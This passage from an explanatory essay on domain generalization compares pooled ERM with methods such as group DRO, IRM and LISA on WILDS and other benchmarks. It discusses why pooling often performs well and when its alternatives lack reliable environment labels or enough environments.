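The averages also hide large failures. On motor faults, ERM scored at least 76 percent in three operating conditions but 42 percent in the fourth. MOOSA, the best method on this task, reached only 51 percent there. Without training data from that condition, none of the methods tested came close to the 99.8 percent scored by a network trained on it.

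In the Amazon task from WILDS, each reviewer is an environment, and the main score is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Zhu and colleagues list results for one language model, DistilBERT, under five training methods. ERM had the highest average accuracy, 72.0 percent, but only 54.2 percent at the 10th percentile. Group DRO, IRM and CORAL were worse on both measures. LISA, which trains on blends of examples, averaged 70.7 percent and reached 54.7 percent at the 10th percentile. That half-point advantage over ERM is smaller than the 0.8-point uncertainty reported for ERM.

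Part of the 18-point gap under ERM is due to chance. The test set contains about 75 reviews per person, so even if the model were equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile of per-person accuracy would be near 65 percent. Chance does not explain most of the gap, and changing the training objective barely reduced it.

### Why these benchmarks favour pooling

In most image benchmarks, one classifier can be right in every environment. People label the pictures by looking at them, so the label doesn't depend on which environment a picture came from. The environments therefore don't conflict, and with enough data and a flexible enough model, pooling them loses no accuracy. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why ERM does so well on these benchmarks. In the sentiment ratings, by contrast, annotators disagree about the same sentence, so no single prediction can match all of them.

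Ahuja and colleagues find that under covariate shift, invariant risk minimization (IRM) converges to the same predictor as ERM, and their bound on the number of examples IRM needs is never lower than their bound for ERM. IRM's extra constraint is useful only when the relation between some inputs and the label changes across environments, for example because those inputs are effects of the label.

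Specialized methods can also lose accuracy by fitting the training data less well. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that ERM was more accurate than specialized methods in new environments on most problems, although the specialized methods had a smaller accuracy gap between familiar and new environments. A smaller gap doesn't help if accuracy falls in both. The paper attributes the loss to penalties that raise the training risk, and proposes adding a penalty only where it does not raise that risk.

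Li and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that many of these methods mainly change how closely a model fits its training data. They measured the complexity of small networks after training with ERM and with specialized methods. The two groups of networks covered a similar range of accuracy over a similar range of complexity. If they are right, ERM with well-chosen regularization can provide much of the same benefit.

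Pretraining makes the benchmarks even easier. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, has probably already seen most of the styles that benchmarks treat as new. They trained CLIP to forget DomainNet, a benchmark with six visual styles, while continuing to train it on general images. Accuracy on DomainNet sketches was 45.5 percent, compared with 57.2 percent after the general training alone. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 49.7 to 45.5 percent, so some of the loss reflects general damage to the model. The rest suggests that CLIP's good scores on supposedly new styles depend partly on having seen those styles in pretraining.

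### When the alternatives lack what they need

Pooled ERM is often the sensible choice when environment labels are missing or unreliable. In the earlier regression, 10 of the 1,000 records are rare. If someone wrongly marks 5 percent of the common records as rare, only about 17 percent of the records marked "rare" really are. Minimizing the larger excess risk of the two marked groups then gives a coefficient of about 0.16, instead of the $-1.5$ that correct labels would give. The true rare environment still has an excess risk of 17.3, and the common environment's is 0.71, compared with 0.0025 under pooling. The method therefore raises risk in the common environment but gives the rare one little protection. If the labels were entirely random, both marked groups would have the same mix, and group DRO would have the same target predictor as ERM.

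A few environments, such as three hospitals, provide little information about how environments vary, so an estimate of the variance or the 90th percentile of risk across hospitals is mostly guesswork. Three hospitals are also too few to test whether an alternative to ERM works in new ones. A method based on known structure, such as a causal relation that engineers understand, can still be worthwhile with three environments. Without such knowledge, a more elaborate objective adds choices that can't be checked with so few environments.

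When environments are small or noisy, a method that looks for the worst one can also select an environment by chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20 percent in each of 20 environments, and each has 10 test examples. The highest observed error rate will be 40 percent or more about 92 percent of the time. The environment with that rate is no worse than the others, so there is no reason to train harder on it. Pooling avoids this mistake, and so does merging similar environments until each has enough data to measure its error rate.

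Pooling is also reasonable when failures do little harm and people can correct them. A film recommender that misjudges the taste of a new country can retrain on that country's ratings a week later, much as the player in the online game improves after each round. Retraining helps only if the failure produces data that reveal the mistake. A bank that wrongly refuses loans to a rare group of applicants never learns whether they would have repaid, so retraining on its own records cannot correct the error.
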